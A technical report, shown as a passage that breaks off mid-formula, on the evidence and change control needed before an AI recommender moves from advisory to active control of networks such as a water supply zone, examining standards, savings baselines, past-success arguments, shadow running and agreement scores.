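# Validation and change control before an AI recommender takes active control of an operational network

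## Observation-only, advisory and active control

An operational network is infrastructure that delivers a service continuously, such as a power grid, a telecom network, a water system or a cooling plant. Its generators, antennas, pumps or chillers need adjusting as demand changes from minute to minute. Most of these adjustments come from incumbent control, meaning the operators, the rules they follow and the older automatic controllers that already run the equipment. A recommender is an AI system that reads live data from the network and proposes actions or settings for its equipment.

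Operators often start with a recommender that only proposes settings and later consider letting it send them straight to the equipment. Because they cannot shut down the network for a trial, they need to know what evidence should come first, how to collect it during live service, and who should approve the change. The decision depends largely on whether anyone has measured the recommender's performance on this network with its own settings in force, or only inferred it from a vendor's claim, another site or a good record so far.

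### Where a recommender sits

Engineers commonly describe industrial control as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a guide from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, sorts uses of AI by these levels. Level 0, at the bottom, contains the sensors and actuators, such as the pressure gauges, flow meters and pump motors in a water system. Level 1 holds the local controllers, small industrial computers that might start a pump when the water in a tank falls to a set height. Level 2 is the supervisory system, where operators watch the process on screens and send commands. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Business networks sit above level 3.

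CISA and its co-authors place AI that makes recommendations to operators at level 3, where the models are built into the supervisory systems. A typical recommender therefore works above the controllers that do the fast switching, and its proposals reach the equipment through the supervisory system and the people who use it. However, some local controllers now run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing. Large language models mostly belong in the business layers, and the agencies think these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

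*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas power grid, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff real-time recommendations. The tools are meant to help staff respond faster to changes in demand and generation, but the staff still make the decisions.

### An example: pumps in a water supply zone

The running example in this report is an invented water company. In one of its supply zones, pumps lift water into a reservoir, from which it flows to homes. A simple rule starts and stops the pumps based on the reservoir level, and operators override it when they expect an unusual day. The company buys a recommender that reads the reservoir level, flows, pressures and pump states every 15 minutes and proposes pump settings for the next 15. That makes 96 proposals a day, or 35,040 a year. The level rule is the fallback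 and takes over again if anyone switches the recommender off.

The vendor promises 8% lower energy use. If the pumps use 1,000 kWh a day, that would save 80 kWh a day, or an average of about 0.83 kWh per proposal. A warm afternoon when people water their gardens could easily change the day's total by more than that, so nobody can judge a single proposal from the electricity meter. The 8% is also an assumption at this stage, because the recommender has never set these pumps.

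### What changes from one mode to the next

The company can run the recommender in three modes. Suppose that at 05:45 it underestimates the morning peak and proposes running one pump when the zone needs two.

In observation-only mode, also called shadow mode, the recommender reads live data and logs its proposals, but nobody acts on them. If a proposal is bad, the existing control still runs two pumps as usual, and customers notice nothing. At 06:00 the recommender reads a reservoir level that two pumps produced, so its mistake does not affect its next reading. Every proposal in this mode starts from a network that the existing control has kept in order.

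In advisory mode, or open loop, a proposal takes effect only after an operator accepts it. An operator who knows the zone rejects the single-pump proposal and loses a minute, while an operator who accepts it causes low pressure at breakfast time. The effect of an error therefore depends on how carefully operators read the proposals. They receive 32 in an eight-hour shift, and they do slip into accepting them unread. Some readings now result from the recommender's settings and others from the operators' own, depending on which proposals the operators accept, so any result from this mode reflects the recommender and its reviewers together.

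In active control, or closed loop, the recommender's outputs take effect without an operator's acceptance. The second pump stops at 05:45. If no alarm sounds, a customer may be the first person to notice. At 06:00 the recommender reads a reservoir level that its own setting helped to produce. CISA and its co-authors urge caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advise limiting active control without a human in the loop.

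A falling level strongly suggests that one pump was not enough, and the recommender's next proposal may correct this. But if the level sensor is faulty, the next reading will be as wrong as the last, and the recommender, which issues 32 settings between 22:00 and 06:00, can repeat its mistake until someone checks.

Active control also has a slower effect. To save energy, the recommender may let the reservoir run lower at night than the operators ever did. The morning readings then reflect conditions that were rare or absent in the recommender's training data. The agencies' guide lists this mismatch under "model drift", a loss of accuracy when a model meets data that its training data did not represent, and names changes to the production process as one cause. The recommender can cause such a change by itself in active control, but not in observation-only mode, however long the company runs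 it there.

### 3GPP's transition from open loop to closed loop

In 2008, 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, published a procedure for moving from advisory mode to active control. It applies to self-organizing networks (SON), in which software functions choose radio settings that engineers used to enter by hand. One such function keeps each base station's list of neighbouring cells up to date. The current text is ETSI's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2025), the European standards institute's edition of 3GPP's TS 32.500. Advisory mode corresponds to an open-loop function, in which an update takes effect only after the operator responds, and active control to a closed-loop function, in which no response is needed. The procedure begins with the function already in open loop and has no observation-only stage.

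The use case has three preconditions. First, staff have manually defined the initial settings, and those settings are on the base stations concerned. Second, staff have defined a pause point where the function must wait for their confirmation. Finally, the function is running in open loop. 3GPP left the template's assumptions row empty.

The network operator decides when to begin the transition to closed loop. 3GPP adds in a note that this may happen only once the operator has "gained trust in the reliability of the SON" (self-organizing network). Staff then remove the pause point, "either all at once or gradually", and let the function run without it. 3GPP does not explain "gradually", which could mean removing the pause point for a few cells at a time, or in quiet hours before busy ones.

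After the switch, staff periodically check the settings the function has made and verify that network performance still meets or exceeds planned targets. 3GPP marks this step as mandatory. In the same use case, the operator disregards the function and returns to manual operation if the function's output leads to "unexpected network performance".

Much of this is sensible. A person has to confirm each change before the switch, monitoring continues afterwards, and the operator can reverse the decision. But the use case requires no evidence to justify the switch, only the operator's trust. One company might gain that trust from a year of comparisons and another from three weeks without incident and a vendor's persuasion, and both would satisfy the note. The planned targets come in only at the monitoring step, when the function is already in closed loop. Verifying that performance "continues"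 to meet them assumes that it met them before, but no earlier step requires anyone to check this. Even if someone had checked, the results would have come from a period when a person was reviewing every output.

The way back is just as loose. "Unexpected" has no meaning until somebody has written down what to expect.

The water company could follow the whole procedure without having to mention the 8% figure or learning whether its recommender saves energy. Operators could enter the pump settings by hand and confirm each proposal, and the pause point could be removed after a manager declares that the team trusts the system.

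In 3GPP's defence, the document covers concepts and requirements for network management systems, and 3GPP chose not to standardise the algorithms. A single pass mark for functions as different as neighbour lists and fault repair would be hard to write and probably not much use. The document does require some of what a proper test would need. The operator must be able to monitor the results of each function separately, and a piece of network equipment must be able to run with or without the function and change easily between the two. An operator could therefore compare the two conditions and measure the difference, but 3GPP never makes the switch to active control depend on such a comparison.

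3GPP has not revisited the point either. *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2008) contains the same use case with the same note about trust. 3GPP has since changed other parts of the specification, adding a coordination requirement in 2011 to keep functions from harming one another's work and updating a use case about shared base stations in 2014. The condition for closed loop is unchanged in the October 2025 edition.

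### Other names for the modes

ETSI has a second vocabulary, from its group on Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI), which specifies an AI system that assists a separate network management system. *Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); System Architecture* (2021) defines a recommendation mode, in which the AI system offers advice that the management system may ignore, and an optional management mode, in which it sends decisions and commands. The AI system starts in recommendation mode, and if its help is not wanted for any decision, it only watches what the operators do and learns from the effects. That comes close to observation-only mode, but ETSI does not require the AI system to log what it would have done, and without that log its decisions cannot be compared with the operators' decisions.

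Despite its name, management mode is often advisory. A later revision, ETSI (2024), keeps the rule that commands in this mode are subject to approval. The network's side may announce that it approves all commands in advance, and it may withdraw that announcement at any time. Management mode is therefore advisory when commands are approved one by one and becomes active control when they are all approved in advance. This means that the step that matters most for safety is taken by sending a message, without a change of mode. The withdrawal applies only once the AI system has acknowledged it, which is a problem if approval is being withdrawn because the system has stopped responding.

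Approval in ENI need not come from a person either. A "Designated Entity" acting for the network gives it, and ETSI's examples of such entities are network management systems and controllers. If one piece of software sends a command and another approves it, the command has been checked in some way, but no operator has accepted it, so this is active control in the terms used for the water company.

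ENI's condition for the switch is somewhat better than 3GPP's because it concerns the recommendations rather than the operator's state of mind. The Designated Entity can move one category of decisions to management mode when it decides that recommendations in that category "have been verified", and leave the rest in recommendation mode. The water company could verify night-time settings and keep the morning peak under review. But ETSI does not define "verified", so the company would have to devise its own test.

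The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's bulk power system, uses different terms. It divides AI in system operations into active control, co-pilot and decision support. The last two names suggest that the AI helps a person who takes the actions. But NERC's active control also includes systems that need human approval before they act, so a grid engineer who reports that a tool is in active control may be describing what a telecom engineer would call open loop. Before treating such a report as evidence for unattended operation, readers need to find out whether a person accepted each action. From here on, active control means only that the outputs take effect without an operator's acceptance.

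### The switch as a setting

In commercial software, the change from advisory to active control can be very small. *Recommendation*, part of the product documentation from the industrial automation software vendor Kelvin, describes the sequence. An application creates a recommendation for an asset, such as a single pump, and the software checks whether that asset is in open loop or closed loop. In open loop, the recommendation waits on a screen until an engineer accepts or rejects it. In closed loop, the software accepts it automatically and applies all its changes. The sequence includes no check for test results, a pass mark or an approval before the software acts on the asset's mode.

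Kelvin's documentation begins by warning that algorithms do not consistently make optimal decisions, particularly when a company deploys machine-learning models at scale. It presents the engineer's review as the remedy, but closed-loop control removes that review.

In open loop, one recommendation can contain several control changes, and the engineer has to accept all of them or none. A developer can give a recommendation an expiry time, after which the software cancels it. Without one, the recommendation stays valid indefinitely. The water company's proposals should expire after 15 minutes, because a setting calculated from the reservoir level at 05:45 should not still be on the screen at 09:00.

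Kelvin's *Recommendation action* warns that accepting a recommendation only initiates the control change and does not guarantee that the values on the equipment will change. A count of accepted proposals can therefore overstate how often the recommender's settings were in force, and an accurate measurement has to take the pump's actual state from the plant's readings. Kelvin's *Asset details recommendation view* says that the record for each recommendation gives the version of the application that created it and the date it was accepted, whether automatically in closed loop or by operations staff in open loop. An investigator could use this record to work out which mode was in use when something went wrong, but only after the setting had been changed.

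One person at the water company might be able to switch from advisory mode to active control in a few seconds at a screen. From the next quarter-hour, 96 settings a day would reach the pumps without anyone accepting them. If the company wants a test and a named approver before the switch, it has to require them in its own procedures and restrict who can change the mode.

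## Assumed performance and measured performance

If the water company writes its own conditions for switching to active control, one will concern performance, and the vendor's 8% is the obvious figure to use. How much weight that figure deserves depends on how the vendor obtained it.

Measured performance is what happened on this network while the equipment followed the recommender's actions, compared with a fair baseline. Any figure that lacks one of these parts is assumed performance. A result from another company's pumps is assumed because it comes from a different network, and a result from a month of observation-only running is assumed because the operators' settings were in force. A saving on the electricity bill during a month of active control is also assumed if nobody can say what the bill would otherwise have been. Assumed figures, including the vendor's 8%, may still be accurate.

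The baseline causes the most trouble. EVO's *Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018), part of a protocol that energy engineers use to verify savings, points out that nobody can measure a saving directly, because a saving is energy that was not used. Engineers have to calculate it:

savings = (energy in the baseline period − energy in the reporting period) ± adjustments

The reporting period is the time after the change, and the adjustments allow for other differences between the two periods. Suppose the pumps used 30,000 kWh in the 30 days before the recommender took over and 27,600 kWh in the 30 days after. That is a drop of 2,400 kWh, the promised 8%. But suppose it rained more in the second period and customers used 5% less water. If energy use is proportional to the water pumped, the old level rule would have needed only 28,500 kWh in the second period. The saving is then 900 kWh, or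 3.2%. The adjustment removed more than half of the apparent saving even though the meter readings were accurate, so the company has to be able to defend the adjustment as well as the readings.

### Six kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest

The 8% could reach the water company in several forms. Each relies on a premise that people rarely state.

| Basis of the claim | What remains unmeasured | Premise that carries it to this network |
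|---|---|---|
| A vendor's statement | Everything, as far as the company can tell | The vendor tested fairly, on pumps and controls like these |
| A result from another site | This network | The other site's equipment, demand and previous control were similar |
| A simulation or digital twin | The real equipment's response | The model reacts to the recommender's settings as the pumps and reservoir would |
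| An estimate of what would have been saved | The effect of settings that nobody used | Past records reveal what different settings would have done |
| An advisory-mode outcome | The effect of proposals that operators rejected | The operators' review made little difference |
| A live comparison | Conditions that did not occur in the test | The baseline is fair, the meters cover everything affected, and later conditions resemble the test |

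The order of the middle rows is debatable, because a simulation that engineers have checked carefully against this network may well be better evidence than a crude estimate from its records.

The baseline is the most likely weakness in a vendor's claim of an 8% saving. The vendor may have measured the figure honestly at a company that ran its pumps by hand and wasted a lot of energy. The water company already has a level rule and operators who know the zone, so it may have less to save.

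The same problem affects results from other sites. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) cites an earlier review in which reported savings ranged from 2% to 89% for machine learning and from about 5% to 90% for simple heuristics. It attributes the width of these ranges to differences in baselines and in what each study metered. The company can infer little about its own savings from those at another site until it knows what previously controlled that site.

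In a simulation, the recommender can apply its own settings and be tested on the results, which past records do not allow. Much of the research does not go beyond simulation. Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues classified, 18 used only simulation or replayed data and five reached real infrastructure. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, and the reported 95% interval for the simulation-only share is 46% to 82%, so the proportion is rough. Building control shows a similar pattern, however. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error, had applied the controller in a real building.

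The same work describes a controller tested in simulation and in a real building. In simulation, it held temperatures as well as an idealised controller with a model of the building, but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The simulation result looks worse partly because the comparison was with a different controller, and anyone who had seen only that result might have dropped a useful system.

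A digital twin is a simulation kept up to date with live sensor data. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use one to test cooling policies before experts verify them, and report energy savings of up to 4.09% in case studies on a real data-centre cooling system. They warn that models built purely from data generalise poorly beyond the conditions in that data, so they add physical laws to theirs. These laws help the model simulate heat and flow, but they don't cover every kind of fault. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a comparison of advanced heating and cooling controllers in which failures often came from operational problems, such as communication errors, rather than from the algorithms. A simulation that omits the communication link would not show a pump staying at its old setting because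 a message timed out.

Estimates from past records need two further assumptions, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls consistency and sequential exchangeability. Consistency means that the recorded actions produced the recorded outcome. Exchangeability means, roughly, that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. The water company's records probably don't meet the second assumption. Operators start a second pump when they hear about a street festival, and nobody logs the festival. In the data, the reservoir then falls while the second pump runs, so a model could learn that pumping more does not help. The next section covers other limits of observation-only data.

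Advisory-mode outcomes come from the network the recommender will control, but they partly reflect the operators' decisions. If operators reject 5% of the 2,880 proposals in a 30-day month, they block 144 pump settings that would have taken effect in active control, probably including the worst ones.

### When a live comparison measures too little

Only one item in the table can fully count as measured performance: a live comparison, such as alternating days between the recommender and the level rule. Its result can still be wrong if the meters cover too small an area.

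*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a two-zone building during five cold days in Indiana. An advanced controller runs one zone, which has a quarter of the floor area, and lets it get cooler. Heating that zone costs $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. But heat flows into the cooler zone through the interior walls, so heating the rest of the building costs $1.21 more. The true saving is $0.62, about 1.5% of the whole building's cost.

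When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error follows a simple formula:

overestimate ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

Here α₁₂ is how readily heat passes between the two zones, and α₁₀ is how readily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. In the example they are 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the overestimate is about twice the true saving, and the apparent saving is about three times the true one. If a room has no outside walls, α₁₀ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real.

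Researchers have made this mistake in real buildings. Khabbazi and Kircher report that, of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings, 46 described demonstrations that controlled only part of the building. None of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring zones when reporting savings. A later simulation study, *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026), finds that the simple formula works less well when prices change in steps and the building can store heat, because the controller then saves money partly by shifting demand to cheaper hours.

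In a water network, a zone's measured energy saving can exceed the company's actual saving if water flows in from another zone. Suppose a pipe connects the company's zone to a neighbouring one. The recommender lets the reservoir run low, water flows in from the neighbouring zone, and the company's zone uses 80 kWh a day less for pumping. If the neighbouring zone's pumps use 50 kWh a day more, the company has saved 30 kWh a day, or 3%, while the first zone's meter shows a saving of 8%.

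### The 82.1 and 13.4 MWh estimates

In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) used past records to estimate how much energy a cooling plant could have saved, without changing any settings on the plant. The records cover a year at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and contain 49,869 readings at ten-minute intervals, or about 8,311 hours. They conclude that the plant wasted about 85 MWh in 2023 and that small adjustments could have saved up to 82.1 MWh of it, or 13.4 MWh under stricter conditions.

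They first trained a model that uses the computing load, coolant flows and temperatures to predict how much power the cooling and other support equipment draws, which is typically 0.6 to 0.8 MW. On test data, its predictions were off by an average of 0.026 MW. They then compared the predicted power with the actual power in every interval, counting anything above the prediction as excess and counting zero when the equipment drew less. The excess added up to 85.2 MWh.

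The difficulty is that a model with no bias at all will still predict too little about half the time. Across the training and test data together, the model's average error was about 0.0206 MW. If the errors above and below cancel out, the positive ones must add up to half the average error multiplied by the hours:

0.0206 MW ÷ 2 × 8,311 h ≈ 86 MWh

A plant that wasted nothing would show the same "excess" if the model predicted its power with errors of the same size. Some of the 85.2 MWh may be real waste, but this calculation cannot separate it from prediction error. It would also miss waste that goes on all year, because the model's predictions would already include it.

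Jadhav and Liu estimated the recoverable energy by testing small changes on the model for each interval. They raised the coolant temperature by up to 1.5°C, cut flows by up to 10%, and rejected changes that broke their safety rules. They calculated the saving as the plant's actual power minus the model's predicted power under the best permitted change, which gave 126.8 MWh over the year. They then capped each interval's saving at that interval's excess, which reduced the total to 82.1 MWh, their upper bound.

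That subtraction compares a real reading with a prediction. Even a "change" that left every setting alone would show a saving whenever the plant drew more than the model predicted, and the saving would equal the excess. Recovering 96% of the excess is therefore largely a result of how the saving is calculated.

For the stricter figure, Jadhav and Liu kept only changes that stayed within the usual range of the training data and had a predicted saving of at least half the model's average test error. They also required a pause between changes. This left 1,791 changes, in 3.6% of the intervals, with a total saving of 13.4 MWh, worth about $810 a year. They call this a "defensible lower bound" but also describe it as order-of-magnitude guidance. The median saving per change was 35 kW, but the model's error exceeded 50 kW in 13.6% of intervals in the test data. Prediction error alone could easily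 produce 1,791 apparent savings of this size, so the true saving could be close to zero.

Jadhav and Liu put the uncertainty from the model's error at about 13 MWh a year if the error were systematic, which would make 82.1 MWh more than six times as large. But an error of 0.026 MW in the same direction for 8,311 hours adds up to about 216 MWh.

When the calculation reduces the flow, it keeps the temperature of the returning coolant at its recorded value. With the same computers running and less coolant to carry away their heat, the coolant should come back warmer. The calculation also leaves the recent history unchanged, so its estimate for each adjustment leaves out the effects of the previous ones. Running the plant at the new settings would show how much these simplifications matter.

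The 82.1 and 13.4 MWh figures are estimates rather than measured savings, because the plant never ran at the proposed settings. Jadhav and Liu acknowledge that they have not tested the method in closed-loop operation. Their analysis could still help engineers decide which adjustments to try first.

An accurate model is also weak evidence of savings. The Frontier model predicted power usage effectiveness, the facility's total power divided by its computing power, to within 0.01 in 98.7% of test readings. At Frontier's average computing load of about 12 MW, an error of 0.01 corresponds to 120 kW, more than three times the median saving the model was supposed to detect. Ullah and colleagues find that research on data-centre energy rarely connects prediction accuracy to actual energy outcomes.

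### "It has worked so far"

After a few quiet months, someone at the water company will probably argue that the recommender has worked so far, so the next step is low risk. The argument needs four premises:

- The earlier steps went well.
- They would have gone badly if something important had been wrong.
- The next step resembles them in the ways that matter.
- If the next step fails anyway, the damage will be small.

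People tend to check that the earlier steps went well and assume the rest will too. Two large failures, neither involving AI control, show what can happen.

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian telecom company Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information sent to the core routers. Those routers had no overload limit, and the excess data crashed them within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and restoration continued until the next morning.

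Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian telecom regulator, explains why Rogers did not check this change more closely. Rogers had rated the first change in the series as high risk and later ones as medium. The change that caused the outage got a low rating because the company's risk algorithm gave weight to earlier successes. The low rating meant that the change did not need extra scrutiny, higher approval or a laboratory test. According to Xona Partners, industry practice would have been to rate the change as high risk and test it in a laboratory first.

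The earlier phases had gone well, but they were different changes. The core routers failed within minutes of losing the filter, so no earlier phase can have exposed them to the same flood. The success of those phases therefore provided almost no evidence about how this one would go. Because of that success, however, the algorithm skipped the test that might have exposed the problem.

The assumption that damage would be limited was also wrong. Remote staff needed the core network to reach the equipment they had to repair, and many relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers has since replaced the algorithm, and Xona Partners conclude that the new one would have rated the change as high risk.

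The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is a better test of whether earlier steps would have revealed a fault. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, and regularly sends it small files that specify what to look for. One type of file had 21 fields, but the code that read it supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests and the first files of this type all had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. On 19 July, a new file contained a specific criterion in that field, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

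By then CrowdStrike had released four files of this type, in March and April, and all had performed as expected. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives those successes, the March testing and trust in the validation software as the three grounds for releasing the new files. The validation software did not catch the problem because it was written on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values.

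The four successful releases were no evidence about whether field 21 had a fault, because they never used the field and would have succeeded either way. Suppose someone at CrowdStrike had estimated a 10% chance of a fault there. After any number of such releases, the estimate should still have been 10%. If each release had instead carried a 50% chance of exposing the fault, four successes would have lowered the estimate to about 0.7%.

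Past success is good evidence when the next step repeats the earlier ones and a fault would have shown up in them. A pump that has started normally a thousand times will probably start tomorrow. For each month the recommender runs without incident, the company has to ask what could have gone wrong and whether anyone would have noticed. If the level sensor never failed, the month provides no evidence of how the recommender handles a faulty sensor. If operators made corrections during the morning peak every day, the month provides no evidence of how the recommender would handle the peak without them. Moving to active control removes those operators, so the next step lacks the safeguard that protected the earlier ones.

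### Every test assumes something

A sceptical engineer could object that the distinction between assumed and measured performance is overdrawn, because measured savings also rest on assumptions. A measured saving depends on an adjusted baseline, the adjustment depends on a model of demand, and the meters depend on calibration. The engineer might ask why the company should reject the vendor's assumptions and accept its own.

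The objection is right that measurement never removes all assumptions. But the company can check its own, while it may not even know what the vendor's are. The practical reply is to write each one down and give it an owner and a check. LBNL (2019), guidance from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, already asks for something similar when engineers claim savings from meter data. They should describe the model behind the baseline, show how well it fits, and account for non-routine events and the adjustments made for them. For a live test of the 8%, the water company's list might begin like this:

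| Assumption | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use is proportional to water pumped | Energy analyst | Compare the two in last year's records, season by season |
| The neighbouring zone's pumps are not working harder | Network engineer | Read that zone's meter and the flow between the zones on the same days |
| The pumps ran at the recommender's settings | Control engineer | Compare logged proposals with actual pump states |
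| The reservoir sensor is accurate | Maintenance supervisor | Take a manual reading every week |
| No burst main or repair distorted the comparison | Shift manager | Review the incident log before calculating the saving |

Giving each assumption an owner matters because the assumptions that cause trouble are often ones that nobody thought it was their job to check. CrowdStrike's assumption about the 21 values was one of these. Checking it only required comparing two numbers, and CrowdStrike had an automatic check in production by 27 July, after the crash.

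A list of assumptions will leave out any that nobody has thought of, and the company will not be able to check every item before the switch to active control. For example, it cannot burst a water main to test the recommender. The assumption about how the recommender responds to a burst should stay on the list, marked as unchecked, so that whoever approves the switch knows they are accepting it without evidence.

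## What observation-only running can and cannot show

The water company can check several of its assumptions in observation-only mode by comparing some weeks of logged proposals with what the network did. This mainly requires staff time. The comparison is a good way to find faulty inputs and impossible outputs, but a poor way to find out whether the recommender saves energy, however long the company continues it.

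### What the log can test

| Check | What to look for in the pump log |
|---|---|
| Data feeds | Readings from the wrong pump, in the wrong units or not arriving at all |
| Timing | Proposals that arrive after their quarter-hour has begun |
| Missing or bad sensor values | What the recommender proposes when the level reading freezes or drops out |
| Outputs outside limits | Settings the pumps cannot follow, or more starts per hour than the motors allow |
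| Stability of proposals | Switching between one pump and two while the readings hardly change |
| Forecast accuracy | Predicted water demand against metered demand |

These checks find real faults. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane put in charge of cooling plants at two sites, a university and a mixed commercial building. In the first site's data, the team found missing values, physically implausible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the controller's limits. They turned these problems into a checklist, and work at the second site went much faster. The controller also had to turn fresh readings into a decision within one minute. At times it produced no action because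 its limits contradicted one another, leaving no permitted option. Engineers would have been able to see this in a log of the controller's proposals before handing over control.

If no sensor fails during the trial, the company can replay recorded data through a copy of the recommender, freeze the level reading at one value and see what it recommends.

The last two rows of the table need careful reading. The company can score demand forecasts fairly in observation-only mode because households use roughly the same amount of water whichever pumps are running. It cannot fairly score a forecast of the reservoir level under the recommender's own settings, because those settings were never in force.

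Observation-only running can also hide instability. Suppose the recommender proposes starting a second pump at 02:00. Nobody starts it, the level barely changes, and the recommender proposes the same thing at 02:15, so the log looks steady. In active control, the pump would start and the level would rise, and the recommender might stop the pump at 02:15 and start it again at 02:30.

### Sandbox and shadow running in a robot experiment

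An experiment from April 2026 suggests that even a company with a good simulator needs live data at this stage, although it tested embodied agents (AI systems that control a robot body) rather than infrastructure. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a sequence of checks on software upgrades for a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of these three skills, they prepared six sound upgrades and eight with planted faults. The faults included a different expected input format, requests for wider permissions, more erratic movement and poorer recovery from failure.

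After a check of its declared interface and permissions, an upgrade ran in a sandbox, an isolated test with added noise, delays and unavailable tools. It then ran in shadow, where it received the same inputs as the version in control but did not move the arm. In an average run of the experiment, the sandbox revealed 24 cases of drift towards breaking operating rules, 18 stalls and 6 cases of weaker recovery. Shadow running revealed 17 more cases of rule-related drift, some further stalls and 8 cases of unstable retrying, a fault that had not appeared in the sandbox. About 40% of the detected regressions appeared only in shadow running.

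The water company should not expect the same split. The "live" inputs also came from a simulator, the researchers had planted the faults, and a more realistic sandbox would have caught more of them. The percentages also cover only detected regressions, so they leave out any fault that both stages missed.

Qin and colleagues also estimated that, without the shadow stage, unsafe behaviour would have followed 6.2% of activations instead of none, while the arm's success rate would have hardly changed (67.2% against 67.7%). They calculated most of this from recordings, assuming that an upgrade would behave the same in control as it had in shadow. They report that new runs without the shadow stage agreed to within two percentage points, but also list independent re-runs as future work. The assumption may be reasonable for a robot arm that starts each task afresh, but it is much less safe for a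 reservoir, where the effects of one setting last for hours.

### The missing outcomes

At each quarter-hour t, the incumbent control chooses a setting bₜ and the recommender proposes a setting aₜ. Let Yₜ(a) be the energy the pumps would use as a result of setting a. The saving from following the recommender is then:

savingₜ = Yₜ(bₜ) − Yₜ(aₜ)

The log contains Yₜ(bₜ), the outcome at time t, because the pumps ran at setting bₜ. When the recommended setting aₜ equals bₜ, the saving is zero. When they differ, Yₜ(aₜ) is missing, and a longer log only adds more missing outcomes.

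Suppose the company runs the recommender in observation-only mode for 50 days and logs 4,800 proposals, of which 95% match what the incumbent control did. If every proposal had matched, active control would have run the pumps exactly as before, so all of the promised gain and most of the new risk must come from the 240 that differed. The rest of the risk comes from events such as a server crash, which can cause trouble even when the recommender and the incumbent control would have chosen the same setting.

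This allows a rough check of the vendor's promised 8% saving. At 1,000 kWh a day, the pumps use 50,000 kWh in 50 days, so the saving would be 4,000 kWh, or about 16.7 kWh for each of the 240 differences. But the pumps use only about 10.4 kWh in an average quarter-hour, so switching them off completely in 240 average quarter-hours would save 2,500 kWh, or 5%.

The promise could still be true. The differences may fall in the hours of heaviest pumping, or a changed setting may save energy later in the day. The recommender may also depart from the old settings more often once it has changed the reservoir level. The company should ask the vendor which explanation applies, and can do so before any live test.

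Engineers can fill some of the gaps by calculation. If two pumps ran and the recommender proposed running one, they can use the amount of water the second pump delivered to work out how much lower the reservoir would have been 15 minutes later. Energy use is harder to calculate because a pump's efficiency changes with flow and pressure. After four hours, the recommender would have made 16 more proposals from a different reservoir level, and simple arithmetic no longer helps much. Such calculations give assumed performance, but they are an easy way to find dangerous proposals. Before going further, the company should know whether any of the 240 proposals would have emptied the reservoir by morning.

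### Agreement as a pass mark

The agreement rate is easy to compute, which makes it a tempting test. Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a pass mark of this kind. Their target is products sold as AI in which hidden staff do most of the work. Before release, the AI system and a person decide the same tasks, and the person does not see the system's answer. Every disagreement counts as a task that needs a human:

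α = (all tasks − disagreements) ÷ all tasks

The system passes if α reaches a target, such as 0.8. In the one case study reported, a system that began at 0.45 passed at 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering.

That may work for exposing hidden labour, but it is a poor test of a control system because it scores agreement with the incumbent control, not improvement on it. The water company's recommender scores 0.95. An exact copy of the incumbent would score 1.00 and save nothing, while a recommender that found a better way to pump at night, and so differed from the incumbent in 30% of quarter-hours, would score 0.70 and fail. If the zone runs on one pump 90% of the time, a program that always proposes one pump would score 0.90 but leave the zone short of water every morning.

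The score also gives every disagreement the same weight. The 240 differences could all be harmless, or one of them could drain the reservoir, and α would be 0.95 either way. Raising the target would not fix this, since it would favour copies of the incumbent even more strongly. Mairittha and colleagues accept that their threshold may not suit safety-critical fields, where regulators may require more human oversight whatever the score.

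The disagreements are worth reading because a sudden rise in their number may mean that a data feed has broken, and a cluster at one time of day gives engineers a place to start looking. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's decisions with those of the existing one. Several times they found that the AI controller would have taken the same action as the existing one if its own limits had allowed it. They then worked with Trane to relax those limits. The blind comparison in the α proposal is also a good idea, because an operator who has already seen the recommender's answer may be swayed by it.

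### Estimating one policy from another's records

Off-policy evaluation is a set of methods for estimating how one policy would have performed from records that another policy produced. A policy here is any way of choosing actions, including an operator's habits. The basic method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. For an action a in situation s, the importance weight is:

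w = π(a | s) ÷ b(a | s)

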